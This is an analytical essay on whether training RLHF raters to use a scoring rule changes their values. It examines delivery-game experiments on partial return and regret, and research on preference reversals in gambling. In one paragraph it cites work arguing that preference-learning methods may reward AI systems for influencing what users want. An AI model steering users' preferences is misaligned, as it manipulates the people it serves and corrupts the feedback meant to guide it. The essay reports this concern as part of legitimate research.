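# Can Training People to Express Preferences Differently Leave Their Values Untouched?

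## The claim and five checks on it

Many AI systems learn how to behave from people's judgments. A developer shows someone two chatbot replies, or two routes driven by a simulated car, and asks which is better. With enough answers, a program can estimate what people like, and the developer then trains the system to produce more of it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge are called raters, though some companies call them annotators or labelers.

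Developers seldom let raters judge however they like. Suppose a rater has been judging routes by whether the driver made sensible decisions. A researcher then teaches the rater to add up the points the car has collected so far, ignore where it might go next, and pick the route with the higher total. The rater practices on a few examples, gets corrections, and from then on mostly answers by the new rule. The lesson may have changed only how the rater fills in the form, or it may also have made the rater care a little more about points already collected and a little less about good driving.

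In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught raters this rule in a delivery game. They write that their approach "does not seek to alter the human's unobserved reward function". A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome, and in RLHF it stands for what the rater values. On their account, the training changes only how people get from values to answers. This is the separation claim, that an intervention changed how people express preferences and left their values as they were. The phrase "does not seek to" describes an aim, and researchers can miss their aims. A caption in the same paper goes further and describes influencing preferences "without changing their underlying reward function", which is a claim about what happens inside people and could be false.

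### From comparisons to a trained system

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters have judged the same output, the developer then combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Next, a program fits a reward function to the rankings, and this function can score any new output. Finally, the developer trains the AI system to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

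Fitting the reward function takes an assumption about people. Nobody can observe what a rater values, so the program has to work backwards from the answers, and for that it needs a formula for how answers come out of values. Such a formula is a preference model. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. It makes the probability that a rater picks A over B depend on the difference between their rewards:

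$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the rater values A and B equally, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that the rater chooses A. The chance rises to 73 percent if A leads by one point, and to about 95 percent if it leads by three. The program adjusts its reward function to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the final step, in which the system learns to maximize this reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

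For a single chatbot reply, r(A) is one number and there is little to argue about. For a chain of actions, somebody has to decide what the number sums up, and preference models differ on this. One model, partial return, adds up the rewards collected along the way. Another, regret, measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery. By partial return, winning beats losing, while by regret, buying the ticket was a poor decision whatever the draw. Suppose a rater who cares only about money has to compare a person who bought a ticket and won with a person who kept the price of the ticket. With the same values, the rater could sensibly pick the winner if the question is about what happened, or the other person if it is about how to act.

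This is a good argument that the separation claim is at least possible. It also gives a reason to train raters. If the program assumes partial return but the rater answers by regret, the program will treat a judgment that gambling was foolish as a distaste for winnings, and it will fit the wrong reward function. The developer can either change the formula to match how people judge or train people to judge by the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the training, and nothing in the lottery example suggests that it has to change what anyone wants from money.

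If the separation claim is false, a procedure meant to learn people's values alters them. The learned reward function would then fit the raters better because the researchers had partly shaped the raters' values, and the good fit would look like success. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises a related worry about finished systems. It argues that current methods treat preferences as fixed and may therefore reward AI systems for influencing what users want. With trained raters, the influence would come earlier, from the people who collect the data.

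Such instruction is ordinary practice. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) observe in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behavior. The guidelines behind *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, have raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 while disregarding safety, moral responsibility and any effort to discourage harm. A reply that warns the user and offers little else gets a 0. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, buyers and suppliers of such data agree on intricate documents full of corner cases. A typical contract runs for six weeks, and the first weeks are for calibration. AI systems have taken over more of the judging, but in July 2026 Anthropic still listed "preference selection" among the tasks for which it engages crowd workers.

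A developer might reply that nobody hired the raters for their own values, and sometimes that is right. On what Coyne calls the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would, so following a taught rule is part of the job. If the rule also changed the raters' values, they might have a complaint, but the data would be as good as before. But if a developer treats the labels as evidence of what a community prefers, or gives raters a say because they represent the public, it matters a great deal whether the raters had those preferences before the training.

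### Values, answers and ways of asking

In the separation claim, a value is what a person ranks options by, and it must exist apart from any one way of asking. An expressed preference is the person's answer to a particular question, which may be a choice, a rating, a price or a label. Elicitation is the procedure for getting that answer, including the instructions, the wording and the response scale. Small features of the procedure can matter. Lambert describes a five-point scale on which raters can declare a tie between two replies, and an eight-point scale on which they cannot. A rater with no preference will still express one on the eight-point scale.

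If people's values exist before anyone asks about them, equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking. Decision theorists call this requirement procedure invariance, and Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, counts it among the principles fundamental to theories of rational choice. He explains it by comparison with weighing. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each in turn on a sliding scale. Both methods give the same answer, which is part of the reason for thinking that objects have weights. Choosing between two options is like using the pan balance, and pricing each option is like using the sliding scale, but choosing and pricing often produce different rankings.

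*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman 2012, first published in 1990) requires agreement only between "strategically equivalent" methods, and two questions can look alike without being equivalent. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some raters which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others which path reflected "better decision-making". A person could answer those two questions differently without violating this requirement. So a defender of the separation claim can always say that trained raters are correctly answering a new question with their old values. Sometimes this will be true, but it has to be shown in each case.

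Answers can also change because people's beliefs have changed, even if their values and way of answering have not. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. A rater who believes that the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the same rater is told that the car sometimes swerves, the long road looks better. The rater wants to arrive quickly and safely in both cases, and only the belief about the car has changed. In the paper's study with human raters, priming such beliefs was enough to shift preferences by a statistically significant amount. Anyone who finds that training changed people's answers has to rule out a change in beliefs before drawing any conclusion about values.

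Psychologists and economists have held three views of where an expressed preference comes from. The stored view is that people have a ranking of the options in memory and report it when asked. The discovered view, which goes back to Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is that people have stable preferences but must learn through experience what those are. The constructed view, which Slovic finds best supported, is that people form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

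The separation claim is easiest to state on the stored view. On the discovered view, training might even help, if practice teaches people to report what they wanted all along. *Preference Discovery*, a paper that builds Plott's idea into standard economic theory, cites experiments in which people make fewer errors as they repeat a choice and get feedback. The claim is harder to apply on the constructed view, because there may be no finished preference for the training to leave alone. People can still have values on this view, however. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as constructed from a person's values, norms and reasons, so an answer is evidence about the person's values but is not itself a value.

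### Five checks

No instrument measures a value directly, so the evidence has to come from what people do and say around the training. Five questions are worth putting to any experiment that changed people's answers:

1. Does the change appear when somebody asks in another way, one that the training did not cover?
2. Does it carry over to new material?
3. Does it last once the training stops?
4. Does the person endorse it on reflection?
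5. Does it alter choices with real stakes?

Several of these checks resemble the criteria for a genuine preference in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026): it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what people actually choose and fits with their related attitudes. Those criteria help distinguish a real preference from an answer given only because someone was asked, but they don't show whether the preference existed before the training. A rater whom the training had fully persuaded would meet all of them. Each of the five checks therefore needs a comparison, either with the same people before the training or with similar people who never had it.

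The most direct test is to ask for the same preference in another way. If raters who learned to pick routes by points still steer as sensibly as before when given the controls, the rule looks like a way of answering one question. If their steering changes too, the result is harder to interpret. People who have just been taught a rule may guess that the teacher wants it applied everywhere, and so apply it. Or the training may have changed what a word means to them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can look perfectly consistent while measuring something other than what the developer intended. A change in meaning like this will show up in every question that uses the word.

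If the effect of training carries over to new material, that can also be explained without a change in values, because skills carry over too. A pupil who has learned long division can divide numbers that never came up in class without caring about them any more than before. A failure to carry over doesn't prove that values stayed the same, since it may have other causes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people two rules, and suspected that the raters were tired when one rule had no measurable effect on their answers in a new game.

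Habits persist as well as values, so a lasting change in the preferences people express doesn't show that their values changed. Someone who has driven on the left for thirty years will look the wrong way when crossing a street in Paris, without any attachment to the left side of the road. A change that fades within a week may still have been a real change in values. Persistence does rule out that people followed an instruction only while it was in front of them.

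Endorsement seems to be a more fundamental check, because the people whose values are at issue judge the change themselves. The rater in the cliff example, on learning that the car swerves, would gladly call the old answer a mistake and give it up, while keeping the same values. But training that changed what people care about would also change what they approve of in hindsight, so they would be as content as people who had only corrected a mistake. It helps to ask people before the training what would count as a mistake, or to let them hear the case for both rules before they decide. Neither precaution is complete, and hearing the case for a rule can itself persuade people to want something new.

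When careless answers can lose raters money, a change that persists is unlikely to be mere politeness. But if raters earn a bonus for applying the taught rule correctly, they will apply it, and the result will measure their desire for the bonus. Even a free choice with real money at stake is only one way to elicit a preference, and not necessarily a better guide to the underlying value than other ways. Slovic reviews experiments in which people with money at risk still ranked the same gambles one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them.

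The separation claim is also hard to test because it is a claim that something did not happen. In most of their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had about ten raters in each group, and a check on so few people could easily miss a small shift in what they care about. A check that finds no change supports the claim only if it would have caught a change large enough to matter. For the same reason, the checks are more convincing together than separately. If the new answers appear only on the trained question, disappear when the instruction is removed, and come from people who say they were just following the rule, a hidden change of values is hard to believe. But if people give up money for the new rule a month later, without having seen the trained question again, defenders of the separation claim would have to explain why.

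## Raters taught a scoring rule in a delivery game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran most of their experiments in a computer game where a delivery van moves around a grid of streets one square at a time. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A roadblock deducts another point, and a coin adds 1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50 points, or hits a sheep, which deducts 50. Subjects learned these point values and drove the van around practice maps before they judged anything.

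The subjects then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. Some judged without guidance. The researchers steered the others toward a particular preference model by showing them a number, training them or rewording the question. The team first posted the work in January 2025 with three experiments and later added two more.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that regret describes people's choices better than partial return does. It suggested that designers could nudge people to conform to the regret model, or to another model with attractive properties. The delivery experiments test this idea with three models.

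### Three formulas, one pair of paths

In the formulas, r_t stands for the points for move t. The value of a square, V\*(s), is the most points the van could still collect from there, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it could collect if it had to start with move a. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in scores.

Partial return is the sum of the points collected along the path:

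$$G(A) = \sum_t r_t \qquad P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(G(A) - G(B)\big)$$

Regret is the sum of what each move gave away compared with the best move available. Lower regret is better, so the subtraction runs the other way:

$$R(A) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] \qquad P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)$$

Change in expected return is the difference between the van's prospects after the path, including the points it has already collected, and its prospects before:

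$$\Delta(A) = G(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}) \qquad P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(\Delta(A) - \Delta(B)\big)$$

Suppose that every move costs 1, the destination pays 50 and the van starts six moves away. Perfect driving would earn 44 points, so the starting square has a value of 44. Path A takes three moves, picks up a coin worth 1 and ends seven moves from the destination. Path B takes three moves straight toward the destination and ends three moves away. (Coins in this game stay in place, so assume that the coin is not on the van's way back from the end of path A, where it could collect it again.)

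| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Value of the last square | 43 | 47 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 44 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | −3 | 0 |

Path A is ahead by 1 point on partial return, so the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a rater picks it. Path A is behind by 3 points on regret, which lowers the chance to about 5 percent. Both calculations use the same reward function. A rater could go from almost always choosing B to usually choosing A without changing what a coin, a move or a delivery is worth.

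The coin is the only difference between the points collected on the two paths. If raters answered by regret but the program modeled their answers using partial return, as in the lottery example, it could fit those answers only by giving the coin a value of −3.

The values 43 and 47 assume that the van drives perfectly from then on. A rater who expected it to keep wandering would use different numbers. Dandekar and colleagues studied such beliefs about an agent's abilities. Subjects who trained on regret learned to look for the "biggest possible final score", which requires assuming perfect driving. The training may therefore have changed what some of them expected of the van as well as how they answered.

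When every move has a certain result, regret and change in expected return always agree, as they do in the table. They can differ when the result depends on chance. Suppose the van's best move is to enter a tunnel that is equally likely to lead to a square worth 45 or a square worth 15. Before the move, the van's expected return is 30, ignoring the cost of the move. Regret is zero wherever the van comes out, because entering the tunnel was the best move. Change in expected return is +15 if the van comes out at the square worth 45 and −15 if it comes out at the other.

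### Showing the score, teaching it, rewording the question

In the display experiment, the screen showed 39 subjects the partial return of each path and 43 subjects its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Another 42 saw only the paths. Nobody told the subjects to use the numbers, and everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Showing these numbers could not work in real data collection, because calculating them requires the reward function that the program is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the experiment to find out how easily people's answers could be influenced.

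A second round of the display experiment added 25, 22 and 8 subjects to the three groups, who judged pairs in which one path ended early. As a result, such pairs made up 46 percent of the partial-return group's pairs and 21 percent of the control group's. Most people would presumably choose a finished delivery over an unfinished one, which is also what partial return predicts. If the reported results pool both rounds, this imbalance may explain some of the difference between the groups.

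The training experiment is closer to what a developer might do. It had ten subjects in each of three groups, and every subject judged 50 pairs. The group trained on partial return first learned to calculate the "score so far" and practiced on three paths. They then judged six pairs however they liked. Next, the researchers told them to judge by the score so far, walked them through an example and gave them six more pairs with corrections. Before a last practice set of six, the researchers told them to ignore whether the van looked likely to score well later. The regret group went through the same steps with the highest possible final score in place of the score so far, and the control group had no lesson in how to judge.

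The groups then judged the same 500 pairs but answered different questions. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group was asked "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group was asked which path had the highest "biggest possible final score". So the experiment changed the training and the question together. The trained groups' questions also have correct answers, which a subject can work out by arithmetic even if they prefer the other path.

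In the first version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues called a game with a different reward function an important next test, and they later ran it. Subjects had the same lessons with the van, then learned a new game in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Players lose 5 points for an ordinary move and 15 for a move through an asteroid field, and gain 3 for a gold nugget. Each group again had ten subjects.

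The last two experiments changed only the question. In the ordinary delivery game, nine subjects per group said which path they preferred, which had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", depending on their group. The researchers had proposed the wordings and chosen between them by a ranked vote. In a version with tunnels, ten subjects per group answered the preference question, the decision-making question or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant the last wording to favor change in expected return.

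The table gives the share of answers that a strict version of each formula, with no allowance for chance, predicts correctly.

| Intervention | Target | Subjects (intervention / control) | Control | Intervention | Significant shift toward target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
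| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| New wording, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
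| New wording, tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

The main significance tests use a finer measure, cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a formula gives the recorded answers a lower probability. A subject who picks path A in the example above adds 0.31 to the loss under partial return and 3.05 under regret. By this measure, the new wording in the tunnel game, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did not significantly improve the fit with change in expected return. It did significantly improve the fit with regret, which nobody intended.

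Partial return was easier to instill than regret, probably because people were initially further from it. In most of the experiments, untrained subjects already agreed with regret about 70 percent of the time. Asking them about better decision-making, which was meant to favor regret, did not significantly increase that agreement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was also part of the reason regret training had no measurable effect in the spaceship game. Subjects who had learned regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, averaging 2.4 against 1.2 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also rated themselves worse at working out the number, at 4.6 against 6.0. Both differences are statistically significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so difficulty with the calculation seems a better explanation than fatigue.

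The significance tests deserve some caution because they treat each judged pair as a separate observation. Fifty answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of fifty people, since one person's odd way of judging can affect all fifty of their answers. The large shifts after partial-return training would probably remain significant under a stricter test. I am less confident about the ten-point shift from new wording, which is based on nine people in each group.

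The researchers also excluded many subjects and recruited replacements. In the training experiment they excluded 19 of 49, including 9 of the 19 trained on partial return but only 1 of the 11 trained on regret. In the wording experiment they excluded 33 of 60. They based these exclusions on a survey and on answers given after the intervention, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training.

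### Labels that fit the rule and teach the wrong thing

The researchers wanted raters to conform to the scoring rule so that their answers would yield a better reward function. To test whether they did, the researchers fitted a reward function to each group's answers, worked out how a van would drive if it maximized that function, and scored the driving by the game's real points. They called the driving near-optimal if its score was more than 90 percent of the way from that of random driving to that of perfect driving.

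Displaying the numbers generally helped, and so did regret training. Partial-return training helped in the spaceship game but not in the original delivery game. Subjects given that training in the delivery game had moved a long way toward the formula, but a program that assumed the same formula learned worse from their answers than from the control group's. According to the paper's conclusion, all the training led to better reward functions, but its summary of results contradicts this.

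The likely reason is that answers based on partial return can't show whether moving is good or bad when the paths compared have the same number of moves. If each move earned a point instead of costing one, every three-move path would gain 6 points, and the differences between paths would stay the same. The distinction matters for driving because a van that earned a point per move would score highest by never arriving.

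Pairs in which one path ends early can settle the question, because the two paths then have different numbers of moves. Only 72 of the 500 pairs in the training experiment were of this kind, and the researchers had generated the paths from random moves without making sure they included the kinds they needed. When they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, with answers supplied by the formula, the program produced near-optimal driving more often for every group. They conclude that the missing pairs explain at least part of the failure.

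With more data, the program that assumed partial return learned best from subjects who had trained on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it was learning how much worse each move was than the best one, and using these differences as if they were the points. A van can drive well using these numbers, even though they are not the reward function the subjects were taught. In the spaceship game, regret training also improved the learned driving without making the subjects' answers fit regret any better. Good driving by the trained system is therefore poor evidence that raters followed the intended rule, let alone that their values stayed the same.

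### Values that came with the game

The researchers could calculate partial return and regret only because they knew what every coin and move was worth, having made up the values themselves and taught them to the subjects. When they write that preferences can shift "even when the underlying reward signal is held fixed", they are referring to the table of points in the software. That table would have stayed the same even if every subject had come to care more about collecting coins.

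Economists have long supplied values in this way, by paying people so that they have a reason to want what the experiment requires them to want. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out a theory of the method, which he had developed in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, describes a market for an abstract commodity with no use of its own. Each buyer receives a list of the cash the experimenter will pay them for the units they buy. If the list shows $3 for a unit, a buyer who gets it for $2 makes a dollar. The experimenter therefore knows what the unit is worth to the buyer without asking.

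This works because the buyer can claim the money. Smith compares a buyer without that right to someone who buys shares that carry no claim on the company's earnings. The delivery subjects had no such claim, because they received a flat fee ($7.50 in the training experiment and $3.75 in the wording experiment) regardless of how many points the van collected or how well they judged it. The points were what Smith would call make-believe profits. He accepts that people may care about these as they care about winning a game, and that asking people to act as if profits were real can be informative. But he expects the results to depend more on the experimenter, the subjects and the difficulty of the task than when profits are real.

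Smith also warns that thinking takes effort the experimenter cannot see, and advises making the reward large compared with that effort. Working out regret takes more effort than counting points, and subjects in the delivery game earned nothing extra for it. That could explain why regret training failed in the spaceship game even if nobody was tired.

Paying subjects a flat fee helps test the separation claim, because nobody followed the taught rule to win a bonus. But it also gave them little reason to adopt the supplied values as their own. They may have treated the game as a puzzle about what the van should do, given somebody else's points.

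The way the researchers selected subjects made the subjects' personal values even less visible. The comprehension survey asked for the goal of the game's world, and the fully correct answer was "To maximize profit". The researchers removed anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 or who ever preferred a path ending at a sheep to one that did not. This makes sense for studying people who understand the game, but a subject who understood it perfectly and enjoyed watching the van hit sheep would have counted as confused or inattentive. The experiments screened out the subjects' own values and did not measure them.

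### Did the subjects only learn the game better?

In an appendix, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider another worry, that the interventions may merely have helped subjects understand the points, and that people who understand the points better will fit any sensible formula better. The trained subjects did spend more time with the game, since people without the lessons finished in about half the time.

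The authors reply that everyone in the data had passed the comprehension test. They also point out that in the display, training and wording experiments, each formula, partial return or regret, best fitted the answers of the group steered toward it. If one group had simply understood the points better, its answers should have fitted best under both formulas.

This is a good reply to the idea that better understanding explains everything. Subjects who learned to count the score so far moved away from regret, which is hard to explain by a better grasp of the game. The reply is weaker against a mixture of the two effects, which the authors admit is possible but expect to be small. A group could both understand the game better and follow its rule, and it would still fit its own formula best. There is a hint of this in the wording experiment, where subjects who judged "better decision-making"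 fitted partial return slightly better than the control group did, although the question was meant to move them toward regret. The comprehension test can't exclude a mixture either, because subjects could pass with 3.5 out of 6, so some could have understood the game much better than others.

The tunnel experiment fails the paper's test outright. The answers to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" fitted best under both formulas, regret and change in expected return, a pattern described in the appendix as a sign of better understanding. The appendix's argument does not include this experiment. I would not read too much into the result, because those two formulas resemble each other much more than either resembles partial return, so answers that move toward one will often move toward the other.

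Even a complete reply would leave the separation claim untested, because it would show only that the groups knew the supplied points equally well. A subject might know exactly what a coin is worth in the game and still come to care more, or less, about coins. The answers alone could not reveal this, since the same labels can fit a changed reward function under a different formula.

### What the subjects thought of the rule

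At the end of the training experiment, the researchers reminded subjects of the rule they had learned and asked how often they had agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Their answers are the nearest thing to evidence about their own views. The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the spaceship game, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6.

The partial return results fit the separation claim fairly well. In the spaceship game, subjects answered in line with the rule 86 percent of the time but expressed only middling agreement with it, so they apparently could follow a rule without being persuaded by it. Subjects taught the regret rule, by contrast, agreed with it strongly but followed it no more closely than people who had never learned it.

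The agreement scores also roughly match how untrained people judged. The control group in the training experiment agreed with partial return about half the time and with regret more than two-thirds of the time. If the lessons had persuaded many people that only the points collected matter, agreement with partial return should have been higher.

Still, the researchers asked ten people per group a single question, just after teaching them the rule. They didn't ask it before the training, so an average of 4.2 could include some subjects who started at 2 and were partly persuaded. The researchers take the scores as a sign that regret suited people better, and do not present them as a test of whether values changed.

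I think the training probably left the subjects' values alone, though I base this mostly on the study's setup rather than its results. Judging by the fee, the whole session took about half an hour, and it concerned a cartoon van, so I would be surprised if it changed what anyone cared about. Raters who spend weeks learning to judge chatbot replies about politics or medicine are in a different position, because they often already have views on the subject.

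The delivery game could have included a more direct test with little extra work. After the fifty pairs, the researchers could have asked the trained subjects the control group's question, "Which path do you prefer?", and then let them drive the van again. This would have shown whether subjects applied the rule beyond the question they were trained on, though only for points they had been given earlier in the same session. A test of people's own values has to start with something they wanted before they arrived, most obviously money.

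## Bids and choices that rank the same gambles differently

Nobody has to teach people to want money, so gambles for money avoid the main weakness of the delivery game. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of gambles like this one:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
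| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would accept for it.

Anyone who prefers the safe bet should want more money to give it up, but students who chose the safe bet usually put a higher price on the long shot. Choosing one option while pricing the other higher is called a preference reversal. Across six pairs of bets, the students chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time, and in 83 percent of those cases they priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 percent of the time. Indifference does not explain the reversals, because students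 who chose the safe bet rated the strength of their preference at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not they later reversed.

That experiment involved no money, but in another, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. To get honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the offer amount, and otherwise the student played it. Under this rule, asking for more than a bet is worth cannot raise the offer and may prevent a good sale. The students still reversed in 56 percent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

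### From the laboratory to a casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and described it in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a report that became a journal article in 1973. A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 people, including seven casino dealers, played with their own money. When players chose the safe bet over the long shot, they still priced the long shot higher in 185 of 229 cases, or 81 percent.

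The casino game also had bets that lost money on average, and players could say how much they would pay to get out of them. These bets are a useful control, because someone who enjoys gambling, or who inflates every selling price out of habit, would overvalue bad long shots as well as good ones. Instead, when players had chosen the bad long shot over the bad safe bet, they later put the lower value on the long shot 76 percent of the time, apparently because its large possible loss now dominated the price.

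Economists suspected that psychologists had made a mistake. In 1979, Grether and Plott published experiments which they said, as Slovic quotes them, were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that psychologists had run the earlier studies and subjects may behave oddly around them. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes their main comparison. One group received a flat $7. In the other, one of each subject's decisions was drawn at random and played for real money, so subjects had a reason to take every decision seriously but did not get richer as they went along. Reversals were more common in the group with money at stake. Grether and Plott also tried asking for the amount that would leave the subject indifferent, without mentioning selling, and this made little difference.

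| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real play | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favorable bets | 81% | 10% |
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | 56% | Few |
| Grether and Plott, real play | 70% | Few |

Each percentage is the share of reversals among the cases in which subjects had made that choice. Later economists reduced the rate of reversals somewhat. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the prizes a hundredfold, using play money that subjects exchanged for shares of a real pot. They found reversals after 45 percent of safe choices, against 67 percent for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's data. Researchers eliminated reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties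 for inconsistency.

### How a price comes to favor the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversals because they guessed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward for everything else. The price has to be in dollars, and the prize is the most obvious dollar figure in the bet. The safe bet needs almost no adjustment, because a 99 percent chance of $4 is worth nearly $4. The long shot has to come down from $16 to about $4, and on their account people adjust too little. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below it.

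Some subjects multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the possible loss. This gives $3.96 for the safe bet in the example and $5.28 for the long shot, so anyone who bid this way but chose the safe bet would show a reversal. When people compare two bets directly, they can compare the chances and the prizes separately, so no single number serves as a starting point.

A more general explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that people give an attribute more weight when it comes in the same units as the answer. Slovic gives two reasons for it. Translating a probability into dollars takes effort and introduces error, and a question about dollars draws attention to dollars. A small formula shows how a change of weight can turn a ranking around. Leave out the losses, and let w be the weight on the prize:

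$$\text{score} = (\text{chance of winning}) \times (\text{prize})^{w}$$

The safe bet scores higher when 0.99 × 4^w is greater than 0.33 × 16^w, which simplifies to 4^w < 3, or w below about 0.79. At w = 0.7, the safe bet scores 2.6 and the long shot 2.3, while at w = 1 they score 4.0 and 5.3. An economist who saw only the choices would take w to measure how quickly extra dollars lose their appeal to the person, which should not depend on whether the question asks for a choice or a price.

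Several experiments support the idea that the weights shift. Lichtenstein and Slovic used 49 varied pairs of bets and found that the larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people bid higher for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55). This ratio was unrelated to which bet people chose (−0.03). Differences in the possible loss strongly affected choices but not which bet got the higher bid. Losses, like bids, are in dollars, so matching units cannot be the whole explanation, and the idea that people start from the prize when they set a bid fits this result better.

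Slovic describes a test that replaced the cash prizes with rewards such as a week's movie pass or dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent, as would be expected if prices favor long shots because prizes and prices are both in dollars. Reversals also occur without any gambling. When subjects were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 percent chose the earlier payment, but 75 percent put a higher price on the later one.

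Choices may also be biased. People tend to choose the option that is better on whatever attribute seems most important, perhaps because that is easy to justify. When subjects chose between two highway safety programs, 67 percent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other subjects saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in a figure that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their figures implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. The experiment does not show that the choices reflected people's values better than the figures did.

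### Wrong prices or circular preferences

A theorist could instead accept all these answers as accurate by dropping the assumption that preferences never run in a circle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their choices and prices may conflict even when they report both accurately. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman designed their 1990 experiment to distinguish circular preferences from mispricing.

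Suppose a person chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The researchers also had the person choose between each bet and a fixed sum that fell between the two prices, say $5. Those two extra choices show where the conflict comes from:

| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Circular preferences |
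| $5 | $5 | Long shot overpriced |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Safe bet underpriced |
| $5 | Safe bet | Long shot overpriced and safe bet underpriced |

In the first row, the person prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. In the second, the person asks $6 for the long shot but would rather have $5 than play it.

According to Slovic, subjects reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent, and only 10 percent of the reversals were circular. The other 90 percent violated procedure invariance, because the prices subjects gave conflicted with their choices between a bet and cash. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

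A bet is called "overpriced" when the price a person gives it is higher than their choice between the bet and cash implies. This comparison cannot show which response is correct, so one could also describe the same data by saying that people undervalue long shots when they choose. Slovic himself warns that the labels do not imply that choices reveal the true preference.

### Whether there is a ranking behind the answers

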